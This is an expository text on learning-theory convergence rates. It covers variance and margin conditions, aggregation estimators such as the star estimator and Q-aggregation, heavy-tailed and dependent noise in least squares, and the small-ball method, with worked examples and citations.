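The condition holds for any class when f0 predicts perfectly, so that ℓ_f0 = 0, and the losses lie between 0 and b. Then Var(ℓ_f) ≤ Pℓ_f² ≤ bPℓ_f, so we can take B = b. Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, point out that every class of nonnegative functions bounded by b has this property. In most problems f0 makes errors, and whether the condition holds then depends on the loss, the class and the distribution.

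### Squared loss on a convex class

If |f(X) − Y| ≤ 1 for every f in F, then the squared loss has Lipschitz constant 2. The variance of the loss difference is therefore at most 4‖f − f0‖², and it remains to bound ‖f − f0‖² by the excess risk.

Write ⟨g, k⟩ for the mean of g(X)k(X). The risk of f is ‖f − f*‖² plus a constant, so

R(f) − R(f0) = ‖f − f0‖² − 2⟨f − f0, f* − f0⟩.

If F is convex, it contains f0 + t(f − f0) for every f in F and 0 < t ≤ 1. This function has excess risk t²‖f − f0‖² − 2t⟨f − f0, f* − f0⟩, which cannot be negative because f0 has the smallest risk in F. Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives ⟨f − f0, f* − f0⟩ ≤ 0. Geometrically, f0 is the projection of f* onto F, and the angle at f0 between f* and f is at least 90 degrees. Setting t = 1 in the excess risk then gives R(f) − R(f0) ≥ ‖f − f0‖², so the variance condition holds with B = 4.

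Van der Laan extends the argument to other losses. If F is convex, the loss has Lipschitz constant L and the risk has curvature κ, which is 1 for squared loss, then B = L²/κ. B can be very large. For the logistic loss with predictions between −b and b, L is 1 and κ is half the smallest second derivative of the loss, so B = 2(2 + e^b + e^(−b)), which is about 10 for b = 1 and about 44,000 for b = 10.

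### What goes wrong without convexity

If F contains f*, then f0 = f* and the inner product ⟨f − f0, f* − f0⟩ is zero, so the shape of F does not matter. If F is not convex and does not contain f*, the segment from f0 to f can leave F. The risk may then fall along the segment, because f0 minimizes the risk only over F. The angle at f0 can be acute, and 2⟨f − f0, f* − f0⟩ can cancel almost all of ‖f − f0‖².

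In the extreme case, f and f0 are different functions at the same distance from f*. The excess risk of f is then zero, but the variance of the loss difference is generally positive, so no constant B is large enough. If f instead has a small excess risk Δ, B must be at least the variance divided by Δ.

As an example, take the regression without inputs from the first section, but let Y be +1 with probability (1 + h)/2 and −1 otherwise, for a small h > 0. Let F contain only the constants +1 and −1. The mean of Y is f* = h, which is slightly closer to +1 than to −1, so f0 = +1. The loss difference between the two constants is (Y + 1)² − (Y − 1)² = 4Y. Its mean, 4h, is the excess risk of the constant −1. Its variance is close to 16, so B is about 4/h.

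Empirical risk minimization picks −1 whenever the sample mean Ȳ is negative. Let h = 1/√n. Then Ȳ is approximately normal with mean and standard deviation both equal to 1/√n, so it is negative with probability about 0.16. Picking −1 gives an excess risk of 4/√n, so the expected excess risk is about 0.16 · 4/√n ≈ 0.63/√n. With n = 10,000, the excess risk is 0.04 on about one sample in six and averages about 0.0063. When F contained all the constants from −1 to 1, the typical excess risk at this sample size was about 0.0001.

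The gap h in this example shrinks as n grows. If we keep h at 0.01 and raise n to 100,000, the probability of the wrong choice falls to 0.0008. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, prove a general bound for M functions when the functions and responses lie between 0 and 1. If Δ is the smallest positive excess risk among the M functions, empirical risk minimization picks a function with positive excess risk with probability at most M exp(−nΔ²/8). The rate 1/√n therefore describes the hardest problem at each sample size, while the error on any one problem with finitely many functions eventually falls exponentially.

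### Lower bounds

Other ways of picking one function from F do no better in the worst case. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, consider data vectors with M independent normal coordinates of standard deviation σ. All the coordinates have mean zero except one, which has mean (σ/2)√(log M/n), and the analyst must find it. For large M, the largest sample average among the other coordinates is typically about σ√(2 log M/n), nearly three times the raised mean. They prove that, for some position of the raised mean, any method that picks a single coordinate has an expected excess risk of at least a constant times σ√(log M/n). A method that may mix the M options can achieve an expected excess risk of order (log M)/n.

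Near-ties cause the same trouble in much more general classes. Lecué and Mendelson (2010), in *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm*, study noiseless responses, Y = T(X), where several functions in F minimize the risk. An exact tie is harmless, since each of these functions has zero excess risk. But if we move T toward one of them by a fraction of order 1/√n, that function becomes the unique minimizer, while another often still has smaller empirical risk. Mendelson proved in 2008 that, for every large enough n, there is a slightly shifted target for which empirical risk minimization has excess risk at least c/√n with probability at least 1/12, where c depends on F.

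In the 2010 result, c depends on the number and variety of the tied functions. If one of them is isolated from the rest of F, c is proportional to the expected supremum of a Gaussian process indexed by their loss differences. For M tied functions with nearly independent losses, this supremum is of order √(log M), which matches the bound of Juditsky and colleagues. Lecué and Mendelson note that adding noise to the responses would only increase the lower bound.

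### Minimizing over the convex hull

With squared loss, averaging functions that disagree lowers the risk. If a mixture gives weight ρ_k to the function f_k, then

R(Σ ρ_k f_k) = Σ ρ_k R(f_k) − E[variance of the predictions f_k(X) under the weights ρ_k].

In the example with two constants, +1 and −1 have risks 2 − 2h and 2 + 2h, but their average, the constant 0, has risk 1. So when the sample cannot distinguish two functions that predict differently, their average has lower risk than both.

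The most direct way to use this is to minimize the empirical risk over the convex hull of F. The hull contains all the mixtures, and the variance condition holds there. For a hull of M functions, *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem* (Lecué, 2013) bounds the excess risk relative to the best mixture. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−x), this excess risk is at most a constant times the larger of x/n and ψ, where ψ is M/n if M ≤ √n and √(log(eM/√n)/n) if M is larger.

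No method can improve on ψ, up to constants, when the aim is to match the best mixture. Matching the best single function is easier, and Høgsgaard and colleagues note that minimizing over the hull is suboptimal for this when M is large. Taking the hull can also make an infinite class much richer. For step functions with one threshold, it slows the rate from (log n)/n to n^(−2/3).

### The star estimator

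Jean-Yves Audibert's star estimator searches only a small part of the convex hull of F. It finds the empirical risk minimizer f̂ over F, then minimizes the empirical risk again over the segments from f̂ to members of F. The result, f̃, mixes at most two members of F, so it is generally not an empirical risk minimizer over F.

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, prove that on every sample and for every g in F,

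R_n(g) − R_n(f̃) ≥ (1/18)‖f̃ − g‖_n².

The argument is simplest when g and f̂ have the same empirical risk. Their midpoint then has an empirical risk ¼‖g − f̂‖_n² lower, so f̃ improves on f̂ by at least that much. Both ends of the segment that contains f̃ have empirical risk at least R_n(f̂), so f̃ is the foot of the perpendicular from the responses to that segment. By Pythagoras, its improvement on f̂ equals ‖f̃ − f̂‖_n². Hence ‖g − f̂‖_n is at most 2‖f̃ − f̂‖_n, and by the triangle inequality ‖f̃ − g‖_n is at most 3‖f̃ − f̂‖_n. This gives the inequality with constant 1/9. Extending it to functions g with a larger empirical risk than f̂ halves the constant.

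If F is convex, the segments stay inside it, so f̃ = f̂ and the star estimator is the same as empirical risk minimization. Empirical risk minimization already has the variance condition in this case. The inequality then holds with constant 1 instead of 1/18, by the obtuse-angle argument with sample averages in place of expectations.

### An offset in place of the variance condition

Taking g = f0 in the inequality gives

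R(f̃) − R(f0) ≤ (P − P_n)(ℓ_f̃ − ℓ_f0) − (1/18)‖f̃ − f0‖_n².

The ordinary basic inequality has no such negative term. Here it cancels the fluctuations of functions far from f0, so there is no need for shells or for a bound on the variance in terms of the excess risk. For bounded functions and responses, symmetrization and contraction lead Liang and colleagues to the offset Rademacher complexity,

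E sup { (1/n) Σ [ε_i g(X_i) − c g(X_i)²] : g in G },

where G contains f̃ − f0 and c is a positive constant.

A calculation for N functions shows how the offset produces a fast rate. For a fixed g and given inputs, E exp(2cε_i g(X_i)) is at most exp(2c²g(X_i)²), and the offset contributes a factor that cancels this bound. So the exponential of 2c times the sum in the definition has expectation at most 1. The expected maximum over the N functions is therefore at most (log N)/(2cn), with no term of order 1/√n. For linear functions with d coefficients, maximizing the quadratic expression directly gives d/(4cn).

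For classes with entropy exponent α below 2, Liang and colleagues obtain the rate n^(−2/(2+α)) without assuming that F is convex or contains f*. For a class of M functions, their bound is of order log(max(M, n))/n. Covering the segments can introduce an extra log n, which Audibert's direct analysis avoids.

These rates are for the expected excess risk, which can be misleading when a method may choose a function outside F. The excess risk can then be negative, so its expected value can be small even if it is often large. Progressive mixtures, an older method that averages functions with exponential weights, have this weakness. *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012) reports that the star estimator achieves optimal rates both in expectation and with high probability, without a tuning parameter.

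The high-probability theorem of Liang and colleagues allows unbounded functions, but it requires that, with high probability, ‖g‖_n² ≥ (1 − 1/72)‖g‖² simultaneously for all g in G. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, remove this requirement for bounded functions. They require only that the estimator satisfy an inequality like the one for f̃, possibly with a small error term and a small probability of failure. Unlike the variance condition, which restricts the class and the distribution, this offset condition restricts the estimator. The variance condition cannot cover all estimators that satisfy the offset condition, because a mixture can have negative excess risk, which cannot be an upper bound on a variance.

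Kanade and colleagues also subtract a multiple of ‖g‖² inside the supremum. The quadratic terms control the variance of the supremum, so a new concentration inequality can replace Talagrand's. The resulting complexity is no larger than the classical local Rademacher complexity, up to constants. For the star estimator over M functions, the bound holds with high probability and has the optimal order (log M)/n.

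Høgsgaard and colleagues show that, on a fixed problem, the star estimator's error does not fall exponentially, unlike that of empirical risk minimization. Even if F is finite and contains f*, and f̂ = f*, noise can make a small step toward another function lower the empirical risk. The step is typically of order 1/√n, which adds an excess risk of order 1/n.

Q-aggregation avoids this by choosing mixture weights that minimize an average of the mixture's own empirical risk and the weighted average of its members' empirical risks. The weighted average penalizes any weight on an inferior function, so on a fixed problem the noise eventually becomes too small to offset the penalty as the sample grows. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation achieves both the worst-case rate (log M)/n and zero excess risk outside an event of exponentially small probability. They also construct a countably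 infinite class for which no method can combine the best worst-case rate with this exponential guarantee.

The table compares worst-case rates relative to the best single function for n = 10,000, without constants.

| Method | Rate | M = 10 | M = 1,000 | Minimizes over F itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization | √((log M)/n) | 0.015 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Minimization over the hull | ψ | 0.001 | 0.018 | No, over all mixtures |
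| Star estimator | (log M)/n | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | Only in its first step |
| Q-aggregation | (log M)/n | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | No |

### The margin condition in classification

Averaging does not help in the same way when the loss counts classification errors, because an average of two classifiers is usually not a classifier. Fast rates then depend on the distribution. Let Y be 0 or 1, so that f*(x) is the probability that Y = 1 at input x. The best possible classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, predicts 1 where f*(x) exceeds ½. Suppose that F contains it, so that it is f0. A classifier f pays |2f*(x) − 1| for disagreeing with f0 at x, and its excess risk is

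R(f) − R(f0) = E[|2f*(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f0(X)}].

The two losses differ only where the classifiers disagree, so the variance of the loss difference is at most Pr(f ≠ f0). If |2f*(x) − 1| is at least h for every x, the excess risk is at least h Pr(f ≠ f0), so the variance condition holds with B = 1/h.

Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a weaker margin condition, which allows f*(x) to come close to ½:

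R(f) − R(f0) ≥ (h Pr(f ≠ f0))^θ for every f in F, with θ ≥ 1.

The variance is then at most D^(1/θ)/h, where D is the excess risk. Bartlett and Mendelson call a class with a power bound of this form a Bernstein class. To see the effect on the rate, put the variance into the main term of Bernstein's inequality for a fixed function, as in the first section. This gives D ≤ √(2LD^(1/θ)/(hn)), where L is again the logarithmic confidence term, and solving for D yields

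D ≤ (2L/(hn))^(θ/(2θ−1)).

The rate is 1/n for θ = 1 and approaches n^(−1/2) as θ grows.

The exponent θ depends on how f* crosses ½. Let X be uniform on [−1, 1], let F contain the classifiers that predict 1 above a threshold, and let 2f*(x) − 1 = sign(x)|x|^k. Moving the threshold from 0 to u changes the prediction with probability |u|/2 and increases the risk by |u|^(k+1)/(2(k + 1)), so θ = k + 1.

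| How f* crosses ½ | θ | Rate | At n = 10,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (k = 0) | 1 | n^(−1) | 0.0001 |
| Straight line (k = 1) | 2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.002 |
| Flat, with cost x² (k = 2) | 3 | n^(−3/5) | 0.004 |
| No margin (limit of large k) | ∞ | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, prove upper bounds with these exponents for classes of VC dimension V. If |2f*(x) − 1| ≥ h everywhere and h exceeds √(V/n), the expected excess risk of f̂ is at most a constant times

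(V/(nh))(1 + log(nh²/V)).

For smaller h, the bound is a constant times √(V/n), as if there were no margin. For general θ, they replace V/(nh) and its logarithmic factor with a similar expression raised to the power θ/(2θ − 1). They also show that, for V ≥ 2 and any method, there is a distribution with margin h under which the expected excess risk is at least a constant times the smaller of √(V/n) and V/(nh). The logarithm is unnecessary for some classes, but it is necessary for half-spaces in two or more dimensions, at least when h is bounded away from 1.

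An earlier bound by Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi depends on the error rate of the Bayes classifier instead of the margin. If f* takes only the values ¼ and ¾, this error rate is ¼ and h = ½. For V = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is 0.044 and the margin bound is 0.013. The earlier bound improves on the order 1/√n only if the Bayes classifier is nearly perfect. The margin bound can improve on it even if the Bayes classifier makes many errors, as long as f* is not close to ½ at any input.

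If we count errors instead of squaring them, the example with two constants is also a classification problem with margin h. The choice h = 1/√n is the borderline at which the margin stops helping. A mixture avoids the difficulty for squared loss, but for classification error the lower bound of Massart and Nédélec applies to every method.

If F does not contain the Bayes classifier, their theorem still holds but adds twice the approximation error to the bound. The factor of 2 can be reduced to any number above 1, but this makes a constant elsewhere in the bound larger. With any factor above 1, the bound no longer implies that the risk of f̂ approaches that of f0.

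For richer classes, the rate depends on both the margin exponent θ and the entropy. Tsybakov obtained the rate n^(−θ/(2θ−1+r)) when the entropy, measured by the probability of disagreement, has exponent r below 1. For θ = 1 this equals the earlier rate n^(−2/(2+α)), because the probability of disagreement is the squared distance between two classifiers, so α = 2r. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) describes a randomized classifier that attains Tsybakov's rate without using θ, provided the excess risk is also at most a constant times Pr(f ≠ f0)^θ.

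Empirical risk minimization can be suboptimal even under the margin condition. In *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, Lecué considers M binary classifiers under losses with different degrees of convexity. When the loss is somewhat more than convex, minimizing the empirical risk under this condition is suboptimal with or without a penalty, while mixtures with exponential weights achieve the optimal rate.

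## What if the noise is heavy-tailed, uneven or dependent?

The least-squares bounds so far assumed independent observations, with Gaussian noise or bounded responses. Real responses can include occasional extreme values, vary more at some inputs than at others, or form a time series. We return to least squares with a class F that contains f*, and write ξ_i = Y_i − f*(X_i) for the noise.

### Where the peeling proof needs light tails

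The basic inequality is algebra and holds for any noise:

½‖f̂ − f*‖_n² ≤ (1/n) Σ ξ_i (f̂(X_i) − f*(X_i)).

Cutting the class into shells requires no assumption about the noise either. The noise distribution matters when we bound the probability that the largest noise term in a shell of outer radius r exceeds r²/8. For Gaussian noise, we used Lipschitz concentration to bound this probability by exp(−nr²/(512σ²)).

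Noise is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of some normal variable, so all bounded noise qualifies. Lipschitz concentration can fail for sub-Gaussian noise, but chaining still gives a probability bound of the form exp(−cnr²/σ²), for some constant c, on shells beyond the critical radius, as in van de Geer's thesis.

If we know only that E|ξ|^p is finite for some p, the noise tail may decay as slowly as a power of the distance, and no exponential bound is possible. Han and Wellner (2017), in *Convergence Rates of Least Squares Regression Estimators with Heavy-Tailed Errors*, apply Chebyshev's inequality to each shell. For p ≥ 2, their bound on the probability that f̂ lies in shell j beyond the distance tδ_n is proportional to 4^(−j)/t². The sum over the shells still converges, although each shell's bound is a quarter of the previous one rather than its fourth power, as it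 was with Gaussian noise.

With a sharper moment inequality, the probability that the error exceeds tδ_n is at most a constant times t^(−p). Reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 therefore multiplies the bound on the squared error by 100 if p = 2 and by 10 if p = 4. The Gaussian bound depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm. Kuchibhotla and Patra (2019), in *On Least Squares Estimation Under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors*, note that a tail of order t^(−p) is the best possible for least squares under p moments.

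### The rate with p finite moments

Han and Wellner assume that the noise is independent of the inputs, that the functions in F differ from f* by at most 1, and that the entropy exponent α is below 2. They require slightly more than p finite moments, in the sense that the integral of Pr(|ξ| > t)^(1/p) over t is finite. Then

‖f̂ − f*‖ = O_p(max(n^(−1/(2+α)), n^(−1/2+1/(2p)))).

The left term is the Gaussian rate and the right term comes from the noise. They are equal when 1/(2 + α) = 1/2 − 1/(2p), which gives 1/p = α/(2 + α), or

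p = 1 + 2/α.

If the noise has at least this many moments, heavy tails do not affect the rate. For α = 1, the threshold is p = 3. If p = 4, the noise term n^(−3/8) is smaller than n^(−1/3), so the error is of order n^(−1/3), as for Gaussian noise. If p = 2, the noise term n^(−1/4) is larger and determines the rate. At n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the error is then 0.032 instead of 0.01, and halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 8 times.

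The threshold is higher for simpler classes because their Gaussian rate is faster and so harder to match. The threshold is 5 for α = ½ and falls toward 2 as α approaches 2. The estimator can converge even if the noise has infinite variance. For example, the error is of order n^(−1/6) when p = 1.5. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) gives convergence guarantees for infinite-variance noise that may depend on the inputs, including for classes with α of 2 or more.

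### The multiplier inequality

In the noise term, each ξ_i multiplies the value of a function at X_i. The multiplier inequality bounds the supremum of such sums by suprema with random signs in place of the noise. Let G be a class of functions g, and let ψ be a nondecreasing concave function with ψ(0) = 0 such that, for every k from 1 to n,

E sup |ε_1 g(X_1) + … + ε_k g(X_k)| ≤ ψ(k).

If the ξ_i have the same distribution and mean zero, Han and Wellner prove that

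E sup |Σ ξ_i g(X_i)| ≤ 4 ∫ ψ(n Pr(|ξ| > t)) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

For independent observations, the proof starts with symmetrization, which replaces ξ_i by ε_i|ξ_i| and introduces a factor of 2 in the bound. We then write |ξ_i| as the integral over t of a function that is 1 while t < |ξ_i| and 0 afterwards. The sum becomes an integral over t, and at each t the integrand is the sum of ε_i g(X_i) over the N(t) observations with |ξ_i| > t. The supremum of this integral is at most the integral of the suprema.

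Because the noise is independent of the inputs, these N(t) inputs form an ordinary random sample, and the expected supremum over them is at most ψ(N(t)). The expected value of N(t) is n Pr(|ξ| > t). Since ψ is concave, the expected value of ψ(N(t)) is at most ψ(n Pr(|ξ| > t)) by Jensen's inequality, which completes the proof.

The threshold p = 1 + 2/α follows from this integral. For k observations and exponent α, the critical radius is of order δ_k = k^(−1/(2+α)), and the expected supremum of the sign sums within that radius is of order kδ_k² = k^(α/(2+α)). Functions within δ_n of f* are also within δ_k for every k ≤ n, so we can take ψ(k) = Ck^(α/(2+α)). The integral becomes

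C n^(α/(2+α)) ∫ Pr(|ξ| > t)^(α/(2+α)) dt,

which is finite if the noise has slightly more than (2 + α)/α = 1 + 2/α moments. Dividing by n gives n^(−2/(2+α)), the same order as the squared Gaussian rate. If the noise has fewer moments, we use the larger function ψ(k) = Ck^(1/p) instead. The noise term is then of order n^(−1+1/p), whose square root is the second term of the rate.

An older inequality handled the largest noise value separately and was too weak for this purpose. For α = 1 and p = 4, the proof requires a bound of order n^(−1/6) on 1/√n times the supremum at radius n^(−1/3). Han and Wellner's inequality gives this order, while the older one gives only n^(−1/28). At n = 1,000,000, these powers of n are 0.1 and 0.61.

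### Why the rate cannot be improved

For some classes with exponent α, such as Hölder classes, no estimator has a worst-case rate faster than the Gaussian term, even under Gaussian noise. The other term is unavoidable for least squares, as a simple class shows.

Let f* = 0, let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1], and let F contain the zero function and the indicators of all intervals of length at least k/n, where an indicator equals 1 on its interval and 0 elsewhere. This class has finite VC dimension, so it satisfies the entropy condition for every α above 0. An interval's indicator fits the data better than the zero function if the sum of 2ξ_i − 1 over the inputs in the interval is positive.

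With p finite moments, the largest of n noise values can be of order n^(1/p), up to logarithms. If it is positive, the sum for an interval of length k/n around its input is about 2n^(1/p) − k, since the other noise values in the interval contribute only about √k. With k = n^(1/p), some indicator therefore has a smaller squared error on the data than the true function. Every indicator in the class has a squared norm of at least k/n = n^(−1+1/p), which is the square of the noise term in the rate. With n = 10,000 and p = 2, one noise value of about 100 can raise the fitted function from 0 to 1 on an interval containing about 100 inputs.

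Han and Wellner's worst-case benchmark is the set of indicators for all but the shortest intervals. Their formal lower bound covers values of p that grow slowly with n and matches the upper bound up to a factor of (log n)².

Other estimators can avoid the noise term. If the noise has median zero, a finite mean and a sufficiently smooth density, minimizing the average absolute error achieves the rate n^(−1/(2+α)) under the same entropy condition. For some function classes, least squares also achieves this rate with fewer moments than the threshold. Monotone functions have α = 1 and a threshold of three moments, but two are enough for the rate n^(−1/3). In the interior of the input range, a monotone function cannot rise to fit one extreme response and then fall back.

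### Noise that depends on the input

The proof of the multiplier inequality needs the inputs with large noise to be an ordinary sample. If the noise is larger at some inputs than at others, this fails, and even a one-parameter model can converge very slowly. Han and Wellner consider Y = aX + ξ with ξ = εX, where ε is an independent random sign. The least-squares estimate of a has the error

Σ ε_i X_i² / Σ X_i².

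If X has a finite second moment, the denominator grows like n. If Pr(X² > t) also falls like t^(−1.1), the numerator grows like n^(1/1.1), so the error is of order n^(−0.09). At n = 1,000,000 this is 0.28, ignoring constants. With tails closer to t^(−1), the rate can be as slow as any chosen negative power of n.

Kuchibhotla and Patra point out that both the functions and the noise variance are unbounded in this example. They assume instead that the functions are bounded and that the conditional variance E(ξ² | X) is at most a constant σ² at every input. The noise distribution may otherwise depend on the input in any way. If the entropy condition holds for covers that measure distance by the largest pointwise difference between functions, least squares has the same rate as in Han and Wellner's theorem, without requiring the noise to be independent of the input.

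The rate improves if functions close to f* in norm cannot have high, narrow peaks. The local envelope at radius δ is, at each x, the largest value of |f(x) − f*(x)| over all f in F with ‖f − f*‖ ≤ δ. The condition is that this envelope is at most Cδ^s everywhere, for some s between 0 and 1. Bounded functions always satisfy it with s = 0. For Lipschitz functions on an interval, a peak of height h must have width at least of order h, so its squared norm is at least of order h³. Its height is therefore at most of order δ^(2/3), which gives s = 2/3. For smoothness γ in d dimensions, s = 2γ/(2γ + d).

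To see why this helps, consider again a single noise value of size n^(1/p). It can now contribute at most about n^(1/p)δ^s/n to the noise term of a function at distance δ. Setting this equal to δ² gives

δ = n^(−(p−1)/(p(2−s))).

For s = 0, this is the noise term n^(−1/2+1/(2p)), and it shrinks faster as s increases. For p = 2, it is n^(−1/(2(2−s))). For every s, Kuchibhotla and Patra construct a class and a noise distribution with finite variance for which the error is at least of this order, up to logarithmic factors.

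Their upper bounds contain a further term from the entropy, so they need somewhat more moments than this calculation suggests. For covers in the largest pointwise difference, the Gaussian rate holds if

p ≥ (2 + α(1 − s))/(s + α(1 − s)).

They also consider bracketing entropy, which counts pairs of functions that enclose the members of F from below and above. Then p ≥ 2/s is enough if the envelope is of order δ^s and the conditional pth moment of the noise is bounded. The table gives the number of moments sufficient for the Gaussian rate.

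| Class | α | s | Han and Wellner, independent noise | Kuchibhotla and Patra, brackets | Kuchibhotla and Patra, pointwise covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, one input | 1 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Smoothness 2, one input | 1/2 | 4/5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Smoothness 2, three inputs | 3/2 | 4/7 | 2.33 | 3.5 | 2.18 |

The proof combines peeling with truncation. On each shell, Kuchibhotla and Patra separate out the observations for which the noise could push the loss difference above a level B. The remaining part is bounded, so the standard inequalities for suprema apply. Markov's inequality, with p moments, controls the part above B. Raising B shrinks the part above B but increases the range of the bounded part, so they choose B separately for each shell to balance the two.

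The envelope need not shrink at every input. For convex functions on [0, 1] it stays large near the endpoints, but its average third power shrinks fast enough for Kuchibhotla and Patra to obtain an error of order n^(−2/5) log n if the conditional third moment of the noise is bounded. For monotone functions, s is zero if f* is not constant, and their bound gives n^(−1/3) only in the limit of infinitely many moments. Without an envelope condition, their bound for bracketing entropy gives a slower rate than the Gaussian one for every finite p, and they leave open whether it can be improved.

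### The small-ball method

The functions themselves may also be unbounded, as linear functions of Gaussian inputs are. The earlier comparison of empirical and population norms used Talagrand's inequality for bounded functions, so it does not cover this case. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, replaces boundedness with a much weaker condition.

Let F be convex, and let ξ_i now be Y_i − f0(X_i), since F need not contain f*. Expanding the squares gives

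R_n(f) − R_n(f0) = ‖f − f0‖_n² − (2/n) Σ ξ_i (f(X_i) − f0(X_i)).

If this is positive, f cannot be the empirical risk minimizer. We therefore need a lower bound on ‖f − f0‖_n² and an upper bound on the noise term to rule out distant functions. We don't need an upper bound on ‖f − f0‖_n².

A lower bound can hold where two-sided concentration fails. In an example of Mendelson's, |Z| equals 2√n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise, so E Z² is close to 1. In a sample of size n, at least one value equals 2√n with probability about 1/n (1 sample in 100 when n = 100), and the average of Z_i² is then at least 4. A two-sided bound therefore cannot hold with exponentially high probability. But the sample average is never below 1, so a lower bound close to the true mean always holds.

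The small-ball condition requires constants u and q above zero such that

Pr(|f(X) − h(X)| ≥ u‖f − h‖) ≥ q for all f and h in F.

The small-ball condition requires constants u, q > 0 such that every difference g between two functions in the class satisfies |g(X)| ≥ u‖g‖ with probability at least q. This holds, for example, if the fourth moment of every difference is at most a constant times its squared second moment. For a single g, at least nq/2 of the sample inputs then satisfy |g(X_i)| ≥ u‖g‖, except with exponentially small probability. This gives ‖g‖_n² ≥ (u²q/2)‖g‖².

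To obtain a bound for all functions at once, Mendelson counts the inputs at which |g(X_i)| is at least half of u‖g‖. He replaces the count by a continuous function of |g(X_i)|/‖g‖ that rises from 0 at u/2 to 1 at u. This function is bounded and Lipschitz even if g is not, so the bounded difference inequality, symmetrization and contraction all apply. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−nq²/2), every f with ‖f − f0‖ ≥ r satisfies

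‖f − f0‖_n² ≥ (u²q/16)‖f − f0‖²,

provided that the local Rademacher complexity at distance r, defined with absolute values, is less than uqr/32.

For linear functions of d Gaussian inputs, we can take u = 1 and q = 0.317, the probability that a normal variable is more than one standard deviation from its mean. The local complexity is at most r√(d/n), so the condition holds at every r once n exceeds about 10,200d. For bounded functions, the corresponding condition compared the complexity with r² instead of r, so it always failed at small distances.

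The final bound on ‖f̂ − f0‖ is twice the larger of two radii. The first is the smallest r in the norm comparison, which does not depend on the responses. The second is the radius at which the noise term falls below a small multiple of the squared distance. Bounding the second radius still requires some control of the noise, for example through the multiplier inequality.

Keeping the two radii separate also improves the bounds for bounded data when the noise is small. Mendelson considers linear functions of d independent bounded inputs, where the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most R. For n well above d², the classical bound for bounded classes gives a squared error of order R²d/n, whatever the noise level σ. If n is also well above d²σ²/R², the small-ball method gives an error of order σ²d/n. With R = 10, σ = 0.1, d = 100 and n = 100,000, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.00001,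 ignoring constants.

*Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) extends the method to other convex losses, and *Extending the scope of the small-ball method* (2017) applies an extended version to squared loss under the variance condition. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) uses a different requirement, the witness condition, which excludes functions that are worse than f0 only because of rare, very large losses. Neither condition implies the other.

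The small-ball condition excludes many nonparametric classes. If two functions differ by 1 on an interval of probability ρ and agree elsewhere, then Pr(|f − h| > 0) = ρ, so no fixed q works when ρ can be arbitrarily small. Kuchibhotla and Patra note that the classes of Hölder, monotone and convex functions all violate it. The results based on entropy and local envelopes are more useful for such classes.

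### Dependent observations

If the noise values depend on one another but the inputs are independent of each other and of the noise, Han and Wellner's rate still holds when every function in F has mean zero. Without that restriction, if the noise added the same random amount to every response, the estimator could fit that amount with a constant function.

In a time series, the inputs are also dependent. The mixing coefficient β(k) measures how much the past affects the distribution of an observation k steps later. It is the expected total variation distance between that observation's distribution given the past and its unconditional distribution. In the standard argument, called blocking, we cut the sample into n/k blocks of length k and treat alternate blocks as independent, which adds about (n/k)β(k) to the failure probability.

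Blocking can waste most of the sample. If β(k) = exp(−k/10) and n = 10,000, then k must be about 80 to keep the added term below 0.05, which leaves 125 blocks. A bound that treats each block as a single observation replaces n with n/k, which is appropriate in the worst case, where every observation is identical to k − 1 others.

Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, show that squared loss usually allows a better bound. Apply Bernstein's inequality to the block sums of a variable with mean zero and absolute value at most b. With probability at least 1 − η, the sample average is at most

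2√(v log(1/η)/n) + 4bk log(1/η)/(3n),

where v is the variance of a block sum divided by k. If the observations happen to be independent, v is the ordinary variance, and the block length appears only in the term of order 1/n. Hoeffding's inequality would put a factor of k inside the square root even then.

To extend this to a whole class, Ziemann and colleagues require functions with a small norm to have small extreme values too. For bounded functions, this means that the largest absolute value of a difference g is at most a constant times ‖g‖^s for some s above zero, as in the local envelope condition. The term containing k is then small near f0. If F is convex or contains f*, and n is large enough, the squared error is of the order of δ² + v log(1/η)/n. The critical radius δ depends on the class and on v, but not directly on k. Here v is the largest such variance for the noise multiplied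 by a function of norm 1 near f0. Positive correlation in these products still increases v and therefore the bound.

For linear regression with d coefficients and bounded noise that has mean zero given the current and past inputs, v is the ordinary noise variance. The bound is then of order σ²(d + log(1/η))/n, which is the rate for independent data, but the required sample size grows like k²(d + log(1/η)). In the example with β(k) = exp(−k/10) and d = 10, the required sample size is about 135,000 even if all constants in the condition are 1.

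Dependence can also last so long that the coefficients β(k) have an infinite sum. Deb and Mukherjee (2024), in *Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning*, consider β(k) of order k^(−b) and bounded functions with entropy exponent α, measured with brackets in the largest pointwise difference. For b > 1, their bound on the expected supremum of |(P_n − P)f| over the class has the same order as for independent data, n^(−1/2) if α < 2 and n^(−1/α) if α > 2. For b < 1, the order is

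n^(−b/(1+b)) if α < 1 + 1/b, and n^(−1/α) if α > 1 + 1/b.

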